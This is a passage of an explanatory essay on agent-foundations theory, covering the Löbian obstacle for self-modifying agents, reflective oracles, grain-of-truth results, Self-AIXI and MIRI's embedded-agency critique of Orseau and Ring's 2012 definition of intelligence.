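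$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \;\rightarrow\; \varphi$$

The obvious choice is to let the successor use the same theory, so that $T' = T$. After all, the programmers trusted $T$ or they would have picked another theory. But Löb's theorem of 1955 implies that a theory that proves this principle about itself for some statement $\varphi$ also proves $\varphi$. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency:

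1. Suppose $T$ proves that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true.
2. Add the negation of $\varphi$ to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
3. "$T$ does not prove $\varphi$" means the same as "the enlarged theory is consistent". The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. The negation of $\varphi$ contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

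If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the agent's theory proves that 0 = 1. If $\varphi$ is "this action is at least as good as the new fallback", the theory proves this about every action, which makes the new fallback the worst possible policy. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the verifier would accept any proposal that came with a proof.

If the agent uses plain ZFC instead, the principle isn't available and the proof has a gap. The agent then can't justify even an obviously harmless rewrite this way. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described it a year earlier in a draft of about 20,000 words, which they refined at two MIRI workshops and announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats.

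### The button

An agent given the missing principle can put off its goal forever. Suppose its only goal is to press a certain button at some time, and it doesn't care when. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation one step later. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting still gets the button pressed. If its proofs are reliable, the button gets pressed either way, so it may as well wait. At the next step it reasons the same way, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox.

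In their model, pressing the button is worth 1 and waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. The agent can prove that waiting is worth at least 1 if it uses the forbidden principle, but not in plain ZFC, where it falls back on pressing. Fallenstein and Soares therefore described the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and any solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

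The informal version of the paradox requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes. Fallenstein and Soares cited a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements, which Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed partly to get around the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein had found almost the same paradox in it. This is some evidence that the problem extends beyond formal proof, although a system built on logical statements is still closely related to formal proof.

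However, Orseau and Ring's equation can't express the goal of pressing the button at some point, no matter when. Their weights $\gamma_t$ have a finite sum, so events in the distant future hardly count, and the difference in score between pressing the button late and never pressing it shrinks towards zero as the delay grows. If all delays score the same, then never pressing must score the same too. The 2014 model allows an agent with this goal only because $EU$ can be any function.

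### Seven rewrites, or an unlimited number

Since the successor can't use the same theory, the simplest remedy is to give it a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, let $T_1$ be ZFC plus the principle that whatever ZFC proves is true, and let each later theory add the same principle about the one before. An agent that uses $T_7$ can justify a successor that uses $T_6$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses only ZFC and can't justify another rewrite this way. Starting with a later theory allows more rewrites, but programmers have to fix the number of rewrites in advance, and Fallenstein and Soares did not find this remedy satisfactory.

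They thought a different chain more promising. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work done with Christiano at a MIRI workshop. Here the index goes up with each rewrite, so the chain never runs out:

$$T_n := \mathrm{PA} + \bigl(\psi(n) \rightarrow \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\bigr)$$

PA is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and $\mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})$ says that the next theory is consistent. The condition $\psi(n)$ says that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can prove this for any particular $n$, since that only requires decoding $n$ and checking the result, so $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. But PA can't prove $\psi(n)$ for all $n$ at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

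The condition keeps the whole chain consistent. Suppose ZFC contained a contradiction, and let $n$ be the smallest number that encodes a proof of it. Then $T_n$ would add nothing to PA, $T_{n-1}$ would be PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on back to $T_0$. ZFC can prove that each theory in such a finite tower is consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, $T_0$ is consistent", or equivalently "if $T_0$ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". Now suppose $T_0$ is inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. $T_0$ is therefore consistent as long as ZFC is, and the consistency of the other theories follows one by one.

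A proof that the next theory is consistent justifies less trust than a proof that all its theorems are true, but it is enough for statements of the form "for every number $\ell$, a certain check succeeds". If such a statement is false, the check fails for some $\ell$. The next theory can prove that the check fails there, so if it is consistent, it can't also prove the statement. Fallenstein gave the example of an AI with the goal of not destroying the world. In a computable world, it is possible in principle to check whether the world still exists at time $\ell$. "The agent eventually presses the button" has a different form, because no finite amount of waiting refutes it. The chain therefore lets an agent trust its successors to avoid a disaster forever, but not to eventually achieve something.

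To use this chain, Fallenstein and Soares had to write the comparison with the fallback in the permitted form. They went back to a weighted sum over time steps, as in the 2012 definition, and required a proof that for all $s$ and $s'$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{s}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) \;+ \sum_{t=s+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\;\ge\;\; \sum_{t=0}^{s'}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

The left side is the weighted utility of the proposed action up to step $s$, with the maximum utility of 1 assumed at every later step. The right side includes only the fallback's weighted utility up to step $s'$. For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the proposed action gives a utility of 0.5 at every step while the fallback gives 0.6. After four steps the left side is about 0.53 and the right side about 0.56, so the inequality fails and the agent can't approve the action. Each comparison takes a finite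 calculation, provided the utilities are computable. The original model didn't need that assumption, because the agent only had to prove statements about $EU$.

The workshop notes were quick write-ups, and their authors knew that some results might not be new. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, showed that the circular definition of an earlier chain defines exactly one sequence of theories, and remarked that this result might already be in the literature. The existence of a sound chain like Fallenstein's was already a known theorem, which Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay.

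They also report that a program can list an endless chain of theories in which each proves the next one 1-consistent, which means that even its theorems of the form "this program eventually halts" are true. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no such chain for 2-consistency, the next level up, among theories that are themselves 2-consistent. So no refinement of Fallenstein's construction will give an agent both unlimited rewrites and full trust in everything its successors prove, at least if the theories are sound and a program can list them.

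### The Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares describe Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. The Löbian obstacle applies to it directly, because a Gödel machine can't prove that a new machine using the same theory would be consistent.

The machine's fallback, which is to carry on as it is, causes a second problem. To rewrite itself, the machine has to prove that doing so is better than carrying on, but carrying on means relying on a theory whose consistency it can't prove. If that theory were inconsistent, the machine could verify any proposal, and its suggester might happen to propose the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

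In 2013, Orseau objected that the Gödel machine's search for proofs would take far too long. Fallenstein and Soares raised the more serious objection that the proof it needs may not exist, but they still kept the proof search. In a 2012 footnote, Orseau and Ring had mentioned that outsiders could submit new code to a Gödel machine with a proof that it was better, and the machine could adopt the code after checking the proof. They set this aside as a restricted form of outside modification. The suggester-verifier is much the same arrangement, except that the outsider is a component of the agent.

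Five weeks before publishing its interview with Orseau, MIRI published *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser and Fallenstein, 2013), in which MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked why anyone should study agents that rely on proofs. Fallenstein called such agents a toy model and agreed that no realistic AI would prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. She thought they were still worth studying because an AI might rewrite itself many times. If it does so a billion times and its programmers want a 99 per cent chance that its goals survive, a risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite is low enough. No experiment can establish a risk that small for a system that will one day be far more capable than anything its designers can simulate. The only method Fallenstein knew of that could give such confidence was formally verified proof. She expected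 an AI to use proofs for its own code and probabilities to reason about the physical world.

Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein about a suggestion from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. Steinhardt would have started with martingales, a statistical tool that can bound the chance of failure over very long periods even when every step is somewhat random. Fallenstein replied that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but that most rewrites would still need extreme confidence. The reply is reasonable if the AI has to approve a billion deep changes to itself. The case for proofs is much weaker if engineers approve a few changes and test each one.

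### What survived of the 2012 definition

The paper starts from Orseau and Ring's idea that an agent's successor is part of its environment and that the agent has to establish the successor's good behaviour instead of assuming it. The proofs use little else from the 2012 definition. In the equation for the value of a rewrite, every term but one describes a successor that receives an observation and acts on it, as in the traditional framework. The remaining term, $P'(*)\,EU'_*$, covers everything Orseau and Ring's environment could do to an agent, from forging its memory to destroying it. The model also leaves out the environment's role in computing the agent and doesn't limit how long the suggester may take.

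The paper's logical results came from MIRI's own work in 2013. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contained the obstacle and the chain that allows seven rewrites, a report by Yudkowsky contained the paradox, and the December workshop produced the unlimited chain. MIRI's researchers could have written most of the paper without Orseau and Ring's work.

This may be why the 2012 definition was so easy to drop. Eight months after MIRI announced that the AGI-14 conference had accepted the paper, Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* gave the subject a different motivation and a new name, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. The abstract, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, criticises expected utility maximisation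 for failing to reflect this and calls agents that use formal proofs the best model available. It doesn't mention agents computed by their environment, and a dualistic agent would have the same problem with a smarter successor.

MIRI and people close to it pursued the problem in this form. A later forum post, also titled *Vingean Reflection*, reports that Fallenstein's chain and another of her techniques, model polymorphism, each avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. The post adds that researchers were still dissatisfied with these solutions but had not said clearly enough what more they wanted.

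When the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, one question was whether obstacles to finding proofs would also hinder practical systems. MIRI's side replied that such systems need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. That reply makes the claim easier to accept but weakens the link between the theorems and real AI. The computer scientist Ramana Kumar later led an attempt to implement model polymorphism. According to the Future of Life Institute (2019), his team built much of the groundwork and learned what a prototype agent would require. Kumar also thought that logical inductors, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, might solve the self-reference problem.

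In November 2024, Demski was still looking for people to work on tiling agents. A commenter on his post, *seeking collaborators*, asked how much the Löbian obstacle matters if the designers keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become more powerful. Such an agent never has to approve a change to its own top level.

Neither Orseau nor Ring appears to have published a reply to MIRI's paper, although Orseau co-edited the conference proceedings that contained it. When Everitt and his co-authors returned to self-modification in 2016, they worked with AIXI-style expected utilities rather than proofs. Schmidhuber's line of work has also moved away from proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code. They treat this as an approximation of the Gödel machine, and they choose which agents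 to develop further by how well their descendants do on benchmarks.

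## Reflective oracles, the joint result of MIRI and universal-AI researchers

A proof-based agent has trouble trusting a successor as powerful as itself, and AIXI has trouble with an equally powerful opponent for a simpler reason. When two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's list of hypotheses includes no world that contains AIXI, so neither agent has the correct hypothesis.

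Extra computing power doesn't let an agent predict an equally powerful opponent. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, would let an agent predict every ordinary program. But it can't in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves, as an equally powerful opponent would.

MIRI's researchers got around this in 2015 with a different imaginary device. A year later, two of them and Jan Leike of the Australian National University used it in a paper on a problem from Hutter's 2009 list of open questions. The paper shows that the two groups could do formal work together, but the problem they worked on doesn't arise under Orseau and Ring's 2012 definition.

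### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) objected in *Reflective Oracles* that game theory requires the description of a game to list its players, although real players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are. They wanted agents that treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment.

The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. If each runs the other's code to predict it, both run forever. Even if they could somehow predict each other correctly, there would be a contradiction. If the first is going to play heads, the second will play tails, but then the first should have played tails. Starting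 from tails leads to the same contradiction. The game-theoretic solution is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2, but deterministic programs can't choose at random.

A reflective oracle is a device that programs can consult while they run. A question to it consists of a program $M$ and a probability $p$, and the oracle answers 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program $M$ may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. If $M^O$ stands for $M$ running with the oracle $O$, the answers have to satisfy two conditions:

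$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 1) = 1$$

$$P(M^O = 0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 0) = 1$$

When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. This happens when $M$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, and can also happen when $M$ sometimes fails to stop.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0 and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle answered yes with probability 0.3, the program would output 1 with probability 0.7, and the first condition would require the oracle to answer yes every time. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability exactly 1/2.

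Agents in this theory choose between two actions with a single question. Each has a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{(\text{value of heads}) - (\text{value of tails}) + 1}{2},$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes.

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let $x$ be the probability that the first player plays heads, and $y$ the probability that the second does. Heads is worth $y$ to the first player and tails is worth $1-y$, so the first player's comparison program outputs 1 with probability $y$. The second player's outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no to the second player, so $y$ would be 0. It would then have to answer no to the first player too, so $x$ would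 be 0, a contradiction. Assuming $x$ is below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. So $x$ is 1/2, which is possible only if $y$ is also 1/2.

The main theorem generalises this by showing that the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if and only if the oracle satisfies its conditions for the questions the agents ask. A reflective oracle always exists, and every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to at least one reflective oracle.

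The second half of that result is awkward for games with several equilibria, because the oracle, rather than the players' own reasoning, selects which one they play. If two drivers only want to keep to the same side of the road, then with one reflective oracle both keep left, with another both keep right, and with a third each tosses a coin, so they collide half the time. In the first two cases, the drivers coordinate because they consult the same oracle.

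The world in this paper is a program that runs the agent's program as one of its parts. For example, it might pay the agent $20 for outputting 0 and $15 for outputting 1. To compare these payoffs, the agent also needs a program that computes what would happen if its output were replaced by 0 or by 1, and the paper assumes it has one. Such a program is easy to write for a robot with a single output wire. But Emmy, the agent in Demski and Garrabrant's survey, has no well-defined output, so it isn't clear what the program should replace.

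### Predictors that can predict each other

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) applied the oracle to universal AI in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. MIRI released the paper as a technical report before the AGI-15 conference accepted it, according to MIRI's *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015).

Solomonoff's method includes programs that can run forever without printing their next bit, and the first step is to replace them. Suppose that, given the bits so far, a program $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never stops. Its replacement $N$ asks the oracle whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then tosses a coin. On heads, $N$ outputs 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. On tails, it changes the threshold to 3/4 after a yes or 1/4 after a no and repeats the process. Each later round halves the interval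 being searched. $N$ stops with probability 1. It outputs 1 with probability at least 0.3 and 0 with probability at least 0.6, and the oracle's answers determine how the remaining 0.1 is divided.

The new predictor draws one of these replacement programs at random, with short programs more likely than long ones. It keeps the program with probability equal to the program's chance of producing the bits seen so far, and otherwise draws again. Once it keeps a program, it outputs that program's next bit. This amounts to Bayesian prediction, because the predictor rarely keeps programs that fit the past badly.

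The predictor is a program that uses the oracle, so its environment can contain it. The main theorem is that its probabilities converge to the correct ones in any environment that a program with the oracle can compute. One such environment is built to defeat the predictor by always outputting the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. An ordinary deterministic predictor would be wrong every time, but this predictor's probability for the next bit must converge to 1/2, where the oracle can answer the environment's query at random and so make the prediction correct.

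Reflective AIXI extends this to actions. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. In the slides for their AGI-15 talk, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor conceded that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles". They added that real systems that predict one another will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, including what a given program outputs. A reflective oracle removes most of that uncertainty by assumption.

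### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes's rule and always takes the action that looks best. The theorem requires each player to assign positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition called a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that meets this condition. If players consider every strategy in the class, their own best strategies must also be in it, because those are the strategies the other players will face.

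Small classes are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one example is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to use one of these strategies will cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and will then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the best strategy may no longer belong to it.

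Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the class of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, which includes all computable strategies. A Bayesian agent that considers every environment in this class can do its calculations with the same oracle, so the agent is also in the class. Several such agents can therefore share a world, and each has the true world among its hypotheses. AIXI lacks this property, called realizability, when it faces another AIXI.

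An agent can still play badly when the truth is among its hypotheses. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Either could do better, but each has a dogmatic prior that keeps it to its routine.

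For unknown games, the authors therefore used Thompson sampling. Such an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. The random draws make it try actions that a cautious Bayesian agent never would. The main learning theorem is that, in any computable game, the probability that each of these agents is playing within any chosen margin of its best response converges to 1. Equilibrium here covers only the situations that come up, because the agents may never learn what would have happened in the others.

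The paper also claimed that Bayesian agents who know the game converge, as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Leike and Taylor later corrected this with Cole Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They write that the earlier paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. It never constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs, and it wrongly required every player to know that the others are Bayesian. The new paper constructs the class and gives a complete proof.

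The proof has to answer an older argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that rational players can't generally learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, a rational player tosses a coin only if heads and tails have exactly equal value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs. The players' beliefs also include programs that may never stop, and the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. This adjusts the players' beliefs so that the two values are exactly equal, which makes it rational for them to toss fair coins.

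### Why the oracle makes the agent easier to approximate

The 2015 existence proof gave no method for constructing a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. Their program lists all possible questions to the oracle and, at stage $k$, guesses answers to the first $k$ as probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It tests the guess by running the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checking that no answer violates the two conditions. It then looks for a finer guess that agrees with this one and covers one more question. If every such extension fails, it goes back and changes an earlier guess.

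For example, a guess that always answers yes about the program that does the opposite fails once the test runs long enough for that program to finish. Each guess has only finitely many extensions, so the search can return to any stage only finitely many times, and every answer eventually settles. The search never signals that an answer has settled, because a later test might still change it.

A reflective oracle can't decide whether programs stop, even though it answers questions about their output. Leike argues this by contradiction in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). If the oracle could reliably decide halting, a program could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself, instead of asking for it, and then do the opposite. The program would contain no randomness, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer,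 which would be wrong. The oracle's freedom to randomise its answers removes enough information to prevent this.

The agent that uses the oracle is limit-computable because the oracle is. Leike and Hutter had shown that AIXI is not limit-computable, and ties between actions are part of the reason. The reflective agent lets the oracle break ties. If two actions have values 0.7 and 0.6, the agent's comparison program outputs 1 with probability 0.55, and the oracle has to answer yes. If both values are 0.6, any answer is correct, and the search for an oracle only has to settle on one.

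AIXI's other difficulty, the condition of surviving forever, arises because some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing percepts, so the probabilities they assign to percepts can add up to less than 1. The oracle removes this difficulty by assigning all the missing probability to percepts.

| Agent | Environments it considers | Computability |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, taking the exact best action | Those that ordinary programs generate | Not limit-computable |
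| AIXI variant that accepts a small margin and uses the recursive definition of value | Those that ordinary programs generate | Limit-computable |
| Bayesian agent with a suitable reflective oracle, taking the exact best action | Those that programs with the oracle generate | Limit-computable |
| Thompson-sampling agent with the same oracle | Those that programs with the oracle generate | Limit-computable |

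The new agent considers a different class of environments than AIXI does, so the comparison between them isn't exact, and the agent doesn't compute AIXI with fewer resources.

Limit-computability is also a weak guarantee, since nobody can say how long a program must run before its current guess is accurate. The reflective-oracle agent is now as powerful as its environment, whereas an embedded agent is smaller than its environment. The reflective-oracle agent also still has fixed channels for actions and percepts, and nothing outside can edit its memory. Filling the gaps in the probabilities removes one way of representing death, because the class no longer includes worlds in which percepts stop. The agent's destruction would have to appear as further percepts, such as a reward of 0 forever.

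Wyeth and colleagues raise a different worry, that all the players have to use the same oracle. They find this critical assumption hard to justify for separate agents, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### What each group contributed

The grain of truth problem was on Hutter's list, and reflective oracles came from MIRI. The convergence theorem for unknown games relies on a proof that Orseau published the same year with Leike, Lattimore and Hutter, which shows that Thompson sampling eventually performs as well as possible in general environments. Leike and colleagues thanked Hutter and Everitt for their comments, and cited Orseau's work on learning but not his and Ring's 2012 definition.

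That omission makes sense, because the 2012 definition doesn't have the problem that reflective oracles solve. Its agents are finite patterns of bits that the environment runs. A world containing two of them can be computable, so the evaluator can consider it. The evaluator is incomputable, but it is outside the environment and never has to predict another evaluator. An agent inside the environment that must predict others as powerful as itself does need something like a reflective oracle.

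Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had cited Orseau and Ring and suggested that the oracle might help in studying perfectly Bayesian agents that run on hardware inside their environment. Such work could show which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which from being part of the world. They made the suggestion in a single paragraph on related work, and the 2016 paper doesn't pursue it.

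### An agent that predicts itself

Reflective oracles returned to universal AI through Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Hutter and six colleagues proposed in 2023. AIXI plans by assuming that it will take the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from its past behaviour and takes the action that is best given that prediction:

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h a)$$

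Here $h$ is the history so far, $\xi$ is the agent's mixture of hypotheses about its environment and $\zeta$ is its mixture of hypotheses about its own policy. The formula maximizes over the present action, but at every later step it averages over predicted actions instead of maximizing.

The earlier example of going left or right, with two cycles left, shows the difference. Going left pays 1 under a hypothesis with probability 0.8, and going right pays 3 under the other, with probability 0.2. Suppose Self-AIXI has no idea what it will do next and predicts each action with probability 1/2, whatever it observes. Going left first is then worth 0.8 now and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7 later, or 1.5 in total. AIXI's value for the same action was 2.2, because AIXI assumes that it will use what it learns. Self-AIXI reaches 2.2 only once it has learned to expect good choices from itself. (It goes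 left in both cases here, since going right first is worth 0.2 less each time.)

Wyeth and colleagues connect this design to practical learning systems that run a computationally intensive search over future actions and then train a model to imitate the result. Self-AIXI is the extreme case, in which a model of the agent's own behaviour replaces the search. They also think it arguably describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

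The 2023 paper suggested that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. The argument requires Self-AIXI's real policy to be among the policies it considers possible for itself, but the paper gave no class of policies for which this holds. This is the grain of truth problem applied to the agent's own policy instead of an opponent's. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

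They didn't complete the convergence proof, which needs a further technical condition about situations that the agent's own policy avoids. They note that nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition. They also found a probable slip in the original paper, where one equation doesn't update the agent's beliefs on the action the agent is considering. Taken literally, the equation describes an agent that ignores what its present choice reveals about its later ones.

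### Cooperation between similar agents

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with Hutter in November 2025. The paper relies much more on what an agent's choice reveals, and it takes the idea of embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent and its surroundings. Like joint AIXI, a related variant, the agent uses one distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts, so its own actions can be evidence about other agents.

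This matters when two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by defecting. Agents of the 2015 kind treat it as fixed, because they change only their own output when they compare actions, and so they defect. Suppose instead that the agent believes the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $s$. Cooperating is then worth $3s$ and defecting is worth $s + 5(1-s)$, so cooperation is better if $s$ is above 5/7. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

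Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about itself and the others. The proof assumes a grain of truth, and reflective oracles again supply a class of hypotheses that satisfies this assumption. But the agents may be wrong about how similar they are. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter equilibrium based on the true similarities, but their convergence result is for the subjective one.

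They also prove that an agent with Solomonoff's weighting always expects some connection between its own policy and its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so it starts with more weight. This supports the assumption that similar agents behave similarly, but a positive connection can be very small. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that puts $s$ at 0.6 expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it still defects.

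## What MIRI's "Embedded Agency" said against the 2012 definition

MIRI's researchers built on Orseau and Ring's definition in 2014 but didn't need it for their work on reflective oracles. In their survey "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant granted that the 2012 paper offers a way of thinking about agents smaller than their world, but objected that it defines an agent's intelligence through "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside" and selects an agent to put into the environment. They added that embedded agents can't step outside the universe to think about how to think.

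MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), the part of the survey that contains this passage, came out on 2 November 2018 and credited the definition to Orseau alone. Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated the survey in August 2020. The later text names Ring as well and keeps the objection unchanged. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

- The 2012 definition picks the best starting program from a standpoint outside the world.
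- No embedded agent has that standpoint.
- A theory of embedded rationality should explain how an agent reasons from inside its world.
- The definition therefore isn't such a theory.

### The designer outside the world

The programmers who write the first program are part of the environment, so Orseau and Ring could answer that their designer isn't outside the world. But the equation doesn't describe anything programmers can do. It takes a maximum over every program up to the length limit. There are about $10^{90}$ programs of 300 bits, the length of a short sentence, and no program can calculate the exact value of each one under a universal distribution.

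A game in the MIRI report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates how much the designer would have to know. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes an extremely long calculation even though computing the hash is easy. Long calculations heat the agent, and a thermometer in the box destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

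Soares called this the Heating Up game and used it to criticize Legg's measure of intelligence. That measure can't express the game, because the heat comes from the agent's calculations rather than its actions. The 2012 definition can, because the environment runs those calculations.

A program that takes a single prize scores 1. A program that tries to reverse the hash overheats and scores 0. A program with the answer already written into it opens the box without overheating and scores 10. If the answer fits within the length limit, the definition selects this last program, but to write it, programmers would have to reverse the hash themselves.

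The problem remains even if it is uncertain which box the program will face. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely boxes with different answers, and a program can recognise its box but has room for only 100 answers. It wins 10 prizes if it has the answer and otherwise takes a single prize, so it scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average. The best program is still a list of answers that someone has to work out. The definition ranks all these programs correctly, but only a designer with unlimited computing power could find the best one, so Demski and Garrabrant's description of the designer as super-intelligent is fair.

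In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) thinks the game is a poor argument against AIXI. An approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs can learn from experience which ones cause heat. If it doesn't control them, the game is rather unfair to it, although it can still learn to predict that it will overheat. His criticism doesn't affect the use of the game here, which is to ask who could find the best program.

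Putting the programmers inside the world also raises a new difficulty, because the program they write is then evidence about what sort of people they are. Suppose half of all teams are careful and always write program A, and half are careless and always write program B. The agent survives with probability 0.9 in a careful team's laboratory and 0.3 in a careless team's, whichever program it runs. The definition uses $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$, the probability of what comes next given the program so far. If this is read as an ordinary conditional probability, A's chance of survival is 0.9 and B's is 0.3, because A is a sign of a careful team. If it is read as the effect of putting a program into the machine, the chance is 0.6 for both. Orseau and Ring didn't discuss which reading applies once the programmers belong to the environment.

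Demski and Garrabrant describe this difficulty in general terms. They write that anyone who considers putting different agents into a decision problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, and they call this division "most of the work". The 2012 definition has such a hole only at the first step, when somebody fills in the starting bits.

### Choosing from inside

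Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference between the two standpoints with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and how the world works, and it wants only money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x$, and if I take the $10 I get $y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

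The agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, although one would expect it to take the $10. Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

1. Suppose $S$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of $S$ is then true. The second half is true too, because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
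3. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows its own program.
4. By Löb's theorem, $S$ is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The problem is trivial from outside the agent. The 2012 definition gives this agent a score of 5 and gives 10 to a program that takes the larger bill, so it correctly selects the second. But it doesn't explain how an agent that knows its own program should work out the consequences of an action it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant chose the example because people find it easy and nobody has a formal account of how they do it, not because they worry that intelligent machines will really take the wrong bill.

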